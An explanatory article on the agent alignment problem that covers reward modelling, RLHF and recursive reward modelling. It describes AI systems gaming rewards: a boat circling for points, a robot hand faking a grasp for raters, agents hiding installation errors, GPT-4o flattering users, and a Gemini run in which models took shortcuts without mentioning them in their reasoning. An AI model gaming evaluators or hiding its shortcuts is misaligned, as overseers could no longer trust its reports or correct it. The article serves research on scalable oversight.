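# The agent alignment problem when humans cannot evaluate the outcome

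## The agent alignment problem and why it depends on evaluation

The agent alignment problem is how to create AI agents that behave as their users intend. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a computer or the physical world. The user is the person who sets the task. The user's intentions include anything they forgot to write down or could not have put into words. For example, someone who asks for a faster website also wants it to keep working, but would not think to say so.

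In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws meant to align them with their human operators and built the plot around flaws in those laws. Philosophers and engineers discussed the agent alignment problem informally for decades, and Daniel Dewey gave it a first formal treatment in 2011. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned it into a research programme for machine learning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Their experiments involved agents that played games, whereas developers now build agents on language models, which can write emails, edit code and operate a computer.

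Training an agent means adjusting it towards behaviour that has been rated highly. In a game, the software can use the score as the rating. Most work outside games has no score, so a person has to judge the outcome, such as a design, a program, an answer or a cleaned room. An agent that learns from those judgements can pick up the person's errors as well as their wishes. Whether agents learn to do what people want therefore depends largely on how well people can judge what agents produce.

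### Two surprises

Leike and colleagues motivate the problem with two machines that did something no person would have done. One of them drove a boat.

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers there trained an agent to play a racing game called CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent scoring well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along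 the track.

DeepMind (2020) classed the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards are harmless if every state of the game is assigned a number, called its potential, and the agent's reward for each move is the change in potential (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). A loop then adds up to zero, since the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets instead gave new reward on every lap, which made circling the best available strategy. The agent had learned to maximise its reward, but that reward was for the wrong task.

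The other machine was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game went against all conventional teaching, as the professional player Fan Hui put it for Google Arts & Culture. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes how AlphaGo's play that day surprised the expert commentators. AlphaGo won, and Leike and colleagues credit the move with changing the course of the game.

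Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, compared the two cases in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. In both, an AI system did something a human would not do, but only AlphaGo achieved the intended goal, which was to win. The boat was supposed to finish the race and did not.

This rules out some easy fixes. Blocking every action that no expert would take would stop the boat, but it would also have blocked move 37. Another option is to have the agent copy people, which OpenAI listed among its possible remedies, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to complete the course. But as Leike and colleagues point out, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as whoever it imitates. Imitation therefore gives up the good surprises along with the bad ones. To keep only the good ones, someone has to compare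 the outcome with what the user wanted.

Judging the outcome was easy in these two cases. The rules of Go determine the winner, and anyone can see that a burning boat circling in a lagoon is not racing. The commentators struggled to judge the move, even though the result of the game was easy to determine once it ended. Much of the appeal of judging outcomes is that it can be easier than judging individual actions.

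### A decision problem with no reward function

Leike and colleagues formalize the problem as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's history consists of its actions and observations so far. Its policy is the rule that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action.

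Textbook reinforcement learning also includes a reward function, which gives the agent a number at every step. The agent's objective is to maximize the average of those numbers, or a sum that discounts later ones. Leike and colleagues replace the reward function with a channel through which the user can tell the agent what they want, and they deliberately leave the form of this communication open. The user might demonstrate the task, score attempts, say which of two attempts is better, or write down an objective. Classical reinforcement learning is the special case in which the user writes the whole reward function.

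A solution to the agent alignment problem is a policy that behaves as the user intends, so what counts as a solution depends on the user as well as the environment. A cleaning robot that throws out a stack of old newspapers may solve the problem for one householder but fail badly for a collector next door with an identical flat. The robot cannot learn which user it is serving by studying the flat alone.

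The framing covers one agent and one user, so it leaves out whose preferences an agent should serve, how it should combine the wishes of people who disagree, and when it should disobey. Leike and colleagues call these questions the "preference payload", grant that they matter, and set them aside. They maintain that their approach is neutral between ethical views and between legal systems, as long as someone can supply enough feedback. That is probably right, but it also means that a method that aligns an agent with any user will align it with a malicious one. The line between these questions and alignment is also a bit blurry in practice, since an agent that ignores an obvious slip of the tongue serves the user's intentions by disobeying the user's words.

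### Reward modelling

If nobody can write the reward function, perhaps a machine can learn it. Leike and colleagues call this reward modelling. It works as a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first badly.
2. The user looks at some of what it did and gives feedback, for instance by picking the better of two short clips.
3. A second system, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the user would rate an outcome.
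4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the reward model.
5. The agent's new behaviour goes back to the user, whose feedback corrects the reward model further.

In practice, all of this runs at the same time. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had built a forerunner the year before, and DeepMind (2017) presented it as a step towards systems that non-experts could teach with a modest amount of feedback. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike described how people compare responses from a language model and how their choices are used to train systems such as ChatGPT.

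The design separates what the agent should achieve, which the reward model represents, from how to achieve it, which the agent's policy determines. This spares the user the hard problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions led to a good or bad result. A person who can see that a game was won need not know which move won it, because the reinforcement learning algorithm has to work that out. The user also need not comment on every action, which matters when an agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game. Developers can plug a more capable agent into the same setup. When something goes wrong, they can check whether the reward model misrepresents what the user wants or the agent fails to achieve what a good reward model rewards.

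Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a good enough reward function can exist. Let *H* be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. If *H* is not empty, define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to *H*. An agent that maximises this reward will stay inside *H*, so a correct reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The result is limited, and they treat it as such. It does not guarantee that any reward model can represent the function, or that a person could convey it with a practical amount of feedback.

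The experiments already showed how the loop can fail. Leike described an agent in the Atari game Hero, where players score by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, begin its shot and turn away. The reward model rewarded this as a hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could do it again. Such failures appeared when researchers froze the reward model and kept training the agent against it. In one such run, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance climbed while the true game score plummeted. Earning high reward through a flaw in how the reward is determined, without doing what the user intended, is called reward hacking. Leike and colleagues wrote that the difficulty of preventing it in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

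Their main remedy was to keep a person in the loop to notice the trick and penalize it. This works for Hero, but it depends on the person being able to see that the spider is still alive.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The programme rests on two assumptions, which Leike and colleagues state explicitly. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well when it has enough labelled examples. Image classifiers can tell cats from dogs, for example, even though nobody can precisely define how the two look different. Some intentions may also have no precise definition, in which case they can only be learned. Leike and colleagues concede that learned models are vulnerable to inputs crafted to fool them and do poorly on cases unlike their training data.

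The second, more important assumption is that for many tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Evaluation may require less labour or fewer insights. Leike's example on the podcast was a backflip, which he could recognise on video but could not perform. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they could never do themselves, because the person only has to recognise success.

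Computer science has a precise version of this. Given a map of towns with roads between some of them, the task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. With 20 towns, there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, orders in which to visit them. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but every known method can still take exponential time in the worst case, meaning that each added town multiplies the work. Checking a proposed route takes about a minute by hand, since it only requires confirming that each of the 20 towns appears once and that the 20 roads exist.

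Finding a round trip belongs to a class of problems called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Leike and colleagues compare the agent to whoever proposes a route and the user to whoever checks it. In logical notation, the task is to satisfy ∃*x*. φ(*x*), where the agent supplies a behaviour *x* and the user checks whether it passes the test φ. P and NP are widely believed to differ, which supports the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

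That belief is still well supported. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in late November, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that the question of whether P equals NP is still publicly open, that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, and that even a proof that they are equal might not yield a method fast enough to use. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ. Researchers have regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

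We can learn less from this about people judging agents than one might hope. In the round-trip problem, the test φ is quick, exact and never wrong, and the analogy assumes that the user has a test like that. A theorem separating P from NP would show that some answers are hard to find and easy to check, but not that a city's new transport plan is one of them.

Leike and colleagues note an exception to their assumption that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it: tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose an agent is asked whether a map contains a round trip that visits every city exactly once, and it answers only "yes" or "no". The user would have to solve the problem to evaluate the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, since checking one is typically easier than coming up with one. This works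 well when the answer is "yes", because the agent can give the route as its explanation. It works much less well when the answer is "no", because nobody knows a kind of short proof that covers every map without such a trip, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. A person may also find a wrong explanation convincing.

Everyday examples give more support to the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given after a move to OpenAI, Leike (2023) pointed out that professional sport could hardly exist if spectators couldn't tell who was playing well. Buyers choose between smartphones they could not build. A programmer can confirm a bug they would never have found once someone shows them the line and an input that triggers it. Leike also offered counterexamples. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and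 signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine. A member of the audience objected that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them.

These examples support the assumption, but they are mostly cases where the evidence is easy to see. A spectator sees the whole match. A smartphone buyer can tell which screen looks better, but not whether the software has a security hole. The assumption is about "many" tasks, not all, so whether it holds has to be checked for each task.

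### Outcomes that people cannot judge

Leike and colleagues give several reasons why a user may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly. The outcome may be extremely technical, like machine code, the raw instructions that a processor executes. It may be highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein, or have an enormous number of dimensions, like the internal activity of a neural network. Its effects may be delayed, like those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. It may also just be unfamiliar to humans. Several of these reasons can apply to the same task. Leike and colleagues write that reward modelling by unaided humans does not work for tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. They propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents that people have already trained help them evaluate the next one.

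*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI a month earlier, sorts tasks by the source of their training signal, meaning the labels, scores or rewards a system learns from. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, which a program can generate. For example, a few lines of code can check who won a game of Go. Other tasks need a human signal, as when people label images or judge whether a car is driving "well". For a third group, neither a program nor a person can supply a useful signal. These tasks include designing a transit system, setting economic policy, securing a large computer network and making long-term predictions. The paper describes some of them as "beyond human scale", because one person cannot do the task or take in enough of what the agent sees to judge how it is doing. It is possible in principle to wait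 for results, say by watching economic growth for several years, but an agent that gets one piece of feedback every few years will learn very slowly. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for a hard task by combining solutions to easier pieces of it.

The boat example fits this scheme fairly well. Racing properly, like driving well, is a task with a human signal, but the researchers used the game's score as an algorithmic signal because it was already available.

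When people cannot measure what they want, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to go along with it. Machine translation researchers use the BLEU score, which counts overlaps in wording between a machine's translation and a human one. Leike and colleagues note that such measures are poor stand-ins for real quality and produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. Christiano and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They imagine an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction because long-term benefit to society is too complicated to measure. Satisfaction might be a decent guide when agents behave in ordinary ways, but strong optimisation leads to unusual behaviour. The agent may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

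A person's approval is itself a proxy once the person can no longer tell good outcomes from bad ones. In the 2023 talk, Leike sketched this as a graph. The difficulty of the tasks AI can take on rises as AI improves, but the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected RLHF to start failing where the first line crosses the second.

An alignment failure may go unnoticed. Leike told 80,000 Hours that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find, in the hope that it will generalise to avoiding all mistakes. The system might instead learn to avoid only the mistakes that people find. For example, if a reviewer never notices a certain kind of security flaw, they will give a program the same marks with or without it. The reward model learns from those marks, so it has no basis for scoring the safe version higher.

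## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

The 2017 experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind that led to reward modelling produced an early case of people rewarding a mistake they could not see. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object (a ball in the clip OpenAI published) while people watched short videos and picked the better attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on screen, and the raters approved of it.

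The same method had worked well elsewhere. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated walking with human feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. A grasp is harder to judge on video than a backflip because whether the fingers are touching the ball depends on depth, which a single camera doesn't capture well.

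### How the training loop rewarded a fake grasp

The training did not require the agent to know that raters existed, let alone to want to fool them, although OpenAI's statement that agents can learn to "trick the evaluators" makes the behavior sound deliberate.

The agent starts by moving at random. In some clips the hand happens to overlap the ball on screen, and in others it misses. A rater comparing the two will pick the overlap, since it looks closer to a grasp. Training fits the reward model to those choices, so overlaps get higher scores, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The agent can produce an overlap by closing its fingers around the ball, which takes precise control in three dimensions, or by placing the hand anywhere on the line between the camera and the ball. If both look the same to the rater, both get the same reward, and the second is probably much easier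 to discover by trial and error.

OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Asking raters for more comparisons would not have helped, because they still would not have been able to see how far the hand was from the ball.

More comparisons do help with the Atari agent that only appeared to shoot spiders, because raters can see that the spiders survive. The agent kept getting reward for this trick only because researchers had frozen the reward model.

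The spider trick worked because the reward model wrongly predicted what a person would say, whereas with the hand it predicted the raters' judgments correctly, but the raters were wrong about whether the hand had grasped the ball. Another thousand comparisons from the same camera angle would only have made the reward model's predictions more confident. OpenAI's algorithm also asked people about the pairs of clips where those predictions were most uncertain. That saves labour, but once raters have consistently approved of a fake grasp, the algorithm tends to ask them about other clips instead.

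### What training optimises when raters see only part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of failure mathematically. In the model, the state is everything relevant about the environment at a given moment, including where the ball is. The agent sees the state, but the rater sees only an observation, such as a camera image, and different states can produce the same observation.

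Let *s* be the whole sequence of states in one run, and let *G*(*s*) be its true return, meaning the total reward the user would assign if they saw everything. The rater sees the observations *o* and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind them. The rater then values the run at its average return under that belief:

(*B*·*G*)(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summing over all possible sequences *s*.

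When comparing two runs with observations *o* and *o*′, the rater picks the first with probability σ(β[(*B*·*G*)(*o*) − (*B*·*G*)(*o*′)]). Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β > 0 measures how reliably the rater picks the run they think is better. The rater chooses at random if the runs look equally good, and nearly always picks the better-looking run if the difference is large.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen *s*. This works when the rater sees the full state, because unlimited comparisons then determine *G* up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy. If the rater sees only part of the state, RLHF instead learns *G*_obs(*s*), the value the rater would assign based on what they can see of *s*, even with unlimited data. The agent therefore learns to make its runs look as good as possible to the rater.

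Suppose a rater scores each run 1 if it looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. Policy A succeeds in 60 percent of its runs and visibly fails in the rest, so it averages 0.6. Policy B succeeds in only 30 percent, but another 60 percent are failures that look like successes, so it averages 0.9. Training on these scores favours B, even though it succeeds half as often as A.

The same thing happens in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose a rater sees one run from each policy, picks the one that looks successful, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. B wins 65 percent of the time, whereas A would win 65 percent of the time if the rater could see what really happened.

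A rater who knows that some successes are fake, but cannot tell which policy made which clip, would still rate B above A. If the two policies supply equal numbers of clips, 60 percent of the successful-looking runs are real, so the rater values each one at 0.6. A's average falls to 0.36 and B's to 0.54. To correct the ranking, the rater needs to know that a successful-looking run from B is real only one time in three, which would bring B's average down to 0.3, its true value. A perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy and how the environment works could give correct feedback without watching anything. Lang and colleagues show that such a rater would always get the average right, but they call this case unrealistic.

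### Looking better and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues distinguish two errors a rater can make about a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G*, and the underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*_obs. Each is zero if there is no such excess. In the example above, policy B has an average overestimation error of 0.6 and no underestimation error, while policy A has neither error.

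They then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy, normally the one truly best for the user. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference and raters overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if it does worse than the reference but raters underestimate it less. An agent that overjustifies sacrifices some of what the user wants to get credit for the rest.

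Their main theorem covers cases where the state fully determines what the rater sees. If RLHF ranks a policy above the best one even though it is worse for the user, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF ranks higher looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

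Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log of its output. In one task the agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. It can install CUDA and let any error messages appear in the log, install it with an added instruction that discards error messages, or skip it. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without that instruction. If the installation fails and the error message is discarded, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, a log with no error message looks better than one with an error, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

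The other task is to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to it. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but this produces a long log that the rater would rather not see. If the rater is too suspicious, they assume that the agent skipped the installation when the log shows no output for it, and the agent learns to produce the long log. A rater who is too trusting assumes that the installation succeeded, so the agent learns to skip NumPy.

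A plain installation with the default settings would serve the user best, but training does not lead to it at any level of trust. A successful installation looks exactly like skipping the installation, and a failed one looks worse because it shows an error. A rater would need a different log to do better.

Lang and colleagues calculated how much trust it takes for the agent's behaviour to switch in each task, then tested the calculation by training agents. The results matched it perfectly in the CUDA task and in all but four settings in the NumPy task. The environments were tiny and the raters were simulated, so the experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for how often the problem arises in practice.

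Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student instead spends the whole hour going through the work in great detail, the advisor is better informed, but the student gets no help with what to do next.

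### What can be recovered from partial views

Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, which is part of the problem. Developers could instead model what the rater saw and believed, and use that model to infer what the rater wants from their choices. Lang and colleagues asked how much developers could learn about what the rater wants this way if the model of the rater were exactly right and comparisons were unlimited.

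Sometimes even a perfect model of the rater is not enough to work out what the user values. Suppose the rater sees a successful CUDA installation and thinks it equally likely that the agent threw errors away or left them visible. The rater's choices reveal only the average value of those two cases. If the average is 5, the choices fit equally well whether the user values both cases at 5 or values the installation with visible errors at −90 and the one with hidden errors at 100. An agent that learned the second set of values would go out of its way to hide errors.

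In general, the rater's choices determine *G* up to an added constant and a set of possible changes that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. A change *G*′ belongs to this set if it leaves the rater's valuation of every possible observation the same, so that *B*·*G*′ = 0, and if some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce it. The ambiguity is therefore ker *B* ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns. If the set contains only zero, the choices contain enough information to find the best policy. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can identify the right return function from the choices without a further assumption.

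The NumPy task has no ambiguity. The rater cannot tell a silent success from a skipped installation, but developers who know how the rater forms beliefs can still work out what the rater values from their choices across all the possible logs.

Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings, two for each task. Standard RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. In the CUDA task, where ambiguity remained, this training failed in one setting and succeeded in the other, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck. Their theory explains the two successes in the other task.

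The method does not need a perfect model of the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return function. They also construct a case with ambiguity in which modelling the rater can do harm, because some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

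The harder problem is finding out what raters believe. Beliefs vary from person to person, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the program works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 follow-up by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, analyses when ambiguity remains and replaces the exact model of the rater's beliefs with one broad enough to cover the true model. It proposes building this broader model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, adapted to mimic the rater. The proposal is preliminary and relies on the AI model representing the situation in roughly the way people do.

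Showing raters more may be simpler. OpenAI did this for the robot hand by adding white lines. Where a full view is hard to provide, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on the full view with many based on a partial view. They also suggest letting raters ask the agent about what they cannot see. This would help a great deal if the answers were reliable, but getting an AI system to report the information it has is an unsolved problem.

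### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chatbot developers often collect ratings from ordinary users, who see the reply but not its consequences. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

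OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when researchers tested it separately.

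A thumbs-up usually reflects how a reply felt to read. Someone who is told that their plan to quit their job is brilliant can judge the encouragement immediately, but finds out much later whether the plan was good. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

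This case is less clear-cut than the robot hand. Some people may enjoy flattery and would press the same button even if they knew what it would lead to. In that case nothing was hidden from them, and the problem was that OpenAI rewarded what users liked rather than what was good for them. It is also hard to say how much the buttons contributed, because OpenAI released several changes together.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar blind spot. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that it was safe to release, because they were judging replies from the same position as the people pressing the buttons. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called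 this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good. Like the white lines, a test for sycophancy gives developers information that the original ratings lacked.

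### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. The reasoning shows developers more of what the model is doing, but the model itself produces it. Lang and colleagues deliberately left such cases out of their analysis by assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. Their example of an excluded case was an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing.

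Google ran into a version of this problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

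Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent during the run. The 61 percent figure measures how often words associated with hacking appeared in the reasoning, so it does not mean that 61 percent of the hacks went silent. If hacks increased at the same rate as the signs of hacking in the solutions, silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

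Training can produce this without the model planning to conceal anything. When a shortcut raises the model's score but writing about it is penalized, training makes the model more likely to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The installation agent that threw away its error messages learned to do much the same.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the part of training that assigned rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The accidental penalty occurred in a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow that policy can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts and then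 fix the tasks that reward them.

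## A microchip design too complex for an expert to judge

White lines fixed the robot hand problem by letting people see depth and so judge the grasp, but other outcomes are hard to judge even when nothing is hidden. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike imagined training an agent to design a computer chip. The agent outputs a giant schematic, and the user can zoom in on any part of it, but the design is so complicated that even an expert chip designer could not understand all of it.

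The user still knows what they want from a chip, such as that it does many calculations per second and does not overheat. Checking whether a chip overheats does not require understanding every circuit on it, and another agent might be able to do it. This is the idea behind what Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling.

### Training agents to help with the judging

For the chip, the procedure would go roughly like this:

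1. The user lists the criteria they care about, such as speed and heat.
2. For each criterion, the user sets a new task, which is to help evaluate a chip on that criterion. The heat helper might have to write a report on the chip's thermal properties.
3. If the user cannot judge that report either, they split its evaluation in the same way. They keep splitting until every task at the bottom is one they can judge directly.
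4. The user trains the agents at the bottom first, with ordinary reward modelling. Those agents then help the user judge the agents one level up, and so on until the user can judge the chip designer.
5. Consulting the whole tree about every design would take too long. The user therefore trains a single model to predict the verdict that all these agents and people would reach, and the chip designer trains on its predictions. Leike calls this step distilling the tree.

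Leike did not fully work out how to break down the heat evaluation, but it might go as follows. The accuracy of a thermal report depends on its figures for how much power each part of the chip draws and its method for calculating temperature from power. One helper could check the power figures. Another could apply the method to existing chips, and a person could check the predictions with a thermometer.

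Some branches may never reach a level where a person can judge directly. Leike's example was a book of moral philosophy. A reader can say whether the book is novel and interesting, but real progress in moral philosophy might require the reader to change their values, and Leike did not know how to evaluate whether that change was in the right direction. Chips are easier to judge because much of what people want from them is physical.

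Leike and colleagues describe the general scheme as a sequence of agents, in which agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent *A*ₖ. The help might be summarising large amounts of data, solving a smaller problem that the user has split off, or interpreting what goes on inside *A*ₖ. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The scheme again assumes that judging is easier than doing. Writing a report on a chip's heat should be easier than designing a fast chip that stays cool, and checking the report should be easier still. If this holds at every level, people could train agents on tasks far beyond what they could judge alone.

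Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them. The user takes part at every level, teaching the employees their jobs, teaching the managers how to evaluate, and instructing the chief executive. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the details to agents they have come to trust. The comparison is apt, although bad news does not always reach the top of a large company.

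### How new the idea was

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, OpenAI's proposal for combining solutions to easier pieces of a task. When Vika (2018) announced their method on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether it was just a subset of the work of Paul Christiano, who had developed iterated amplification.

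Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." When the DeepMind team developed their ideas, they had understood amplification quite differently, as training a system to imitate how an expert reasons. Christiano replied that recursive reward modelling fits the framework, but the team seemed to have arrived at it mostly independently. Dai was still unsatisfied because an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively, which nobody in the discussion disputed.

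A year later, on the podcast, Leike said the difference was one of focus. Researchers at OpenAI and the research organisation Ought mostly wanted to build systems that answer difficult questions, whereas DeepMind's team wanted to train agents that act in the world. So the proposal probably added a concrete method for training agents rather than a new principle.

In the discussion, Leike explained that the recursion splits up only the evaluation of a task. In Leike's example, one agent proposes a plan, a second looks for the plan's largest weakness, and the user then decides whether the plan passes in light of that weakness. A reader had thought that agents split up the task itself, as if one agent designed the processor and another the memory.

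In logical notation, adding a helper that looks for weaknesses changes the task from ∃*x*. φ(*x*) to ∃*x* ∀*y*. φ(*x*, *y*), meaning that some plan holds up against any weakness anyone raises. Each further level of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every". Leike and colleagues take this to suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between the two.

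Christiano called the analogy loose because the agents do not find the best possible answer at each step. In practice, a chip design therefore only has to survive the objections that a helper finds, even though the formula requires it to survive every possible objection.

### Criteria that the user leaves out

The list of criteria has to be exhaustive. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user neglects one aspect of the outcome, the agent might optimise it in an arbitrary direction.

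Suppose the user lists speed, heat, power and cost as the criteria. The agent's early designs include error-correcting memory, which repairs bits that stray radiation occasionally flips. The correction circuits take up space and draw power, so an agent that removes them can fit in more processing units. The helpers correctly report that the new chip is faster and cheaper. The verdict is still wrong because the user's list omits reliability, and more accurate helpers would not fix that.

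Omitting reliability from the list of criteria does more harm when training an agent than when instructing a human engineer. An engineer might keep the error correction out of habit, or because they know why it is there. For the agent, a missing criterion has a weight of zero, so training rewards giving up any amount of reliability for the slightest gain in speed.

Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of criteria and another point out what it omits. This could work well when a person recognises an omission as soon as it is mentioned, as most engineers would with error correction. It works less well for a kind of failure nobody has met before. They also suggest judging a list by what happens later in the real world, which could reveal such failures, but only after someone has built the chips.

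On the podcast, Leike expected that human experts would write the lists at first, and that this would be enough for many tasks with trees three to five levels deep. For deeper trees, people might not know how to split up the evaluation. Leike considered training agents to propose the splits, but thought this was a long way off.

### How errors add up

Even with a complete list, the helpers will make mistakes. Suppose five helpers report to the user on a chip, and each relies on five more, which makes 30 in total. Each helper does its job correctly 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and any single error spoils the verdict, the verdict is sound with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent.

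With only the five helpers at the top, the chance that every helper is right would be 77 percent. With a third layer of 125 helpers, it falls to about 1 in 2,800. For a tree of 30 helpers to be as reliable as a single helper that is right 95 percent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.83 percent of the time.

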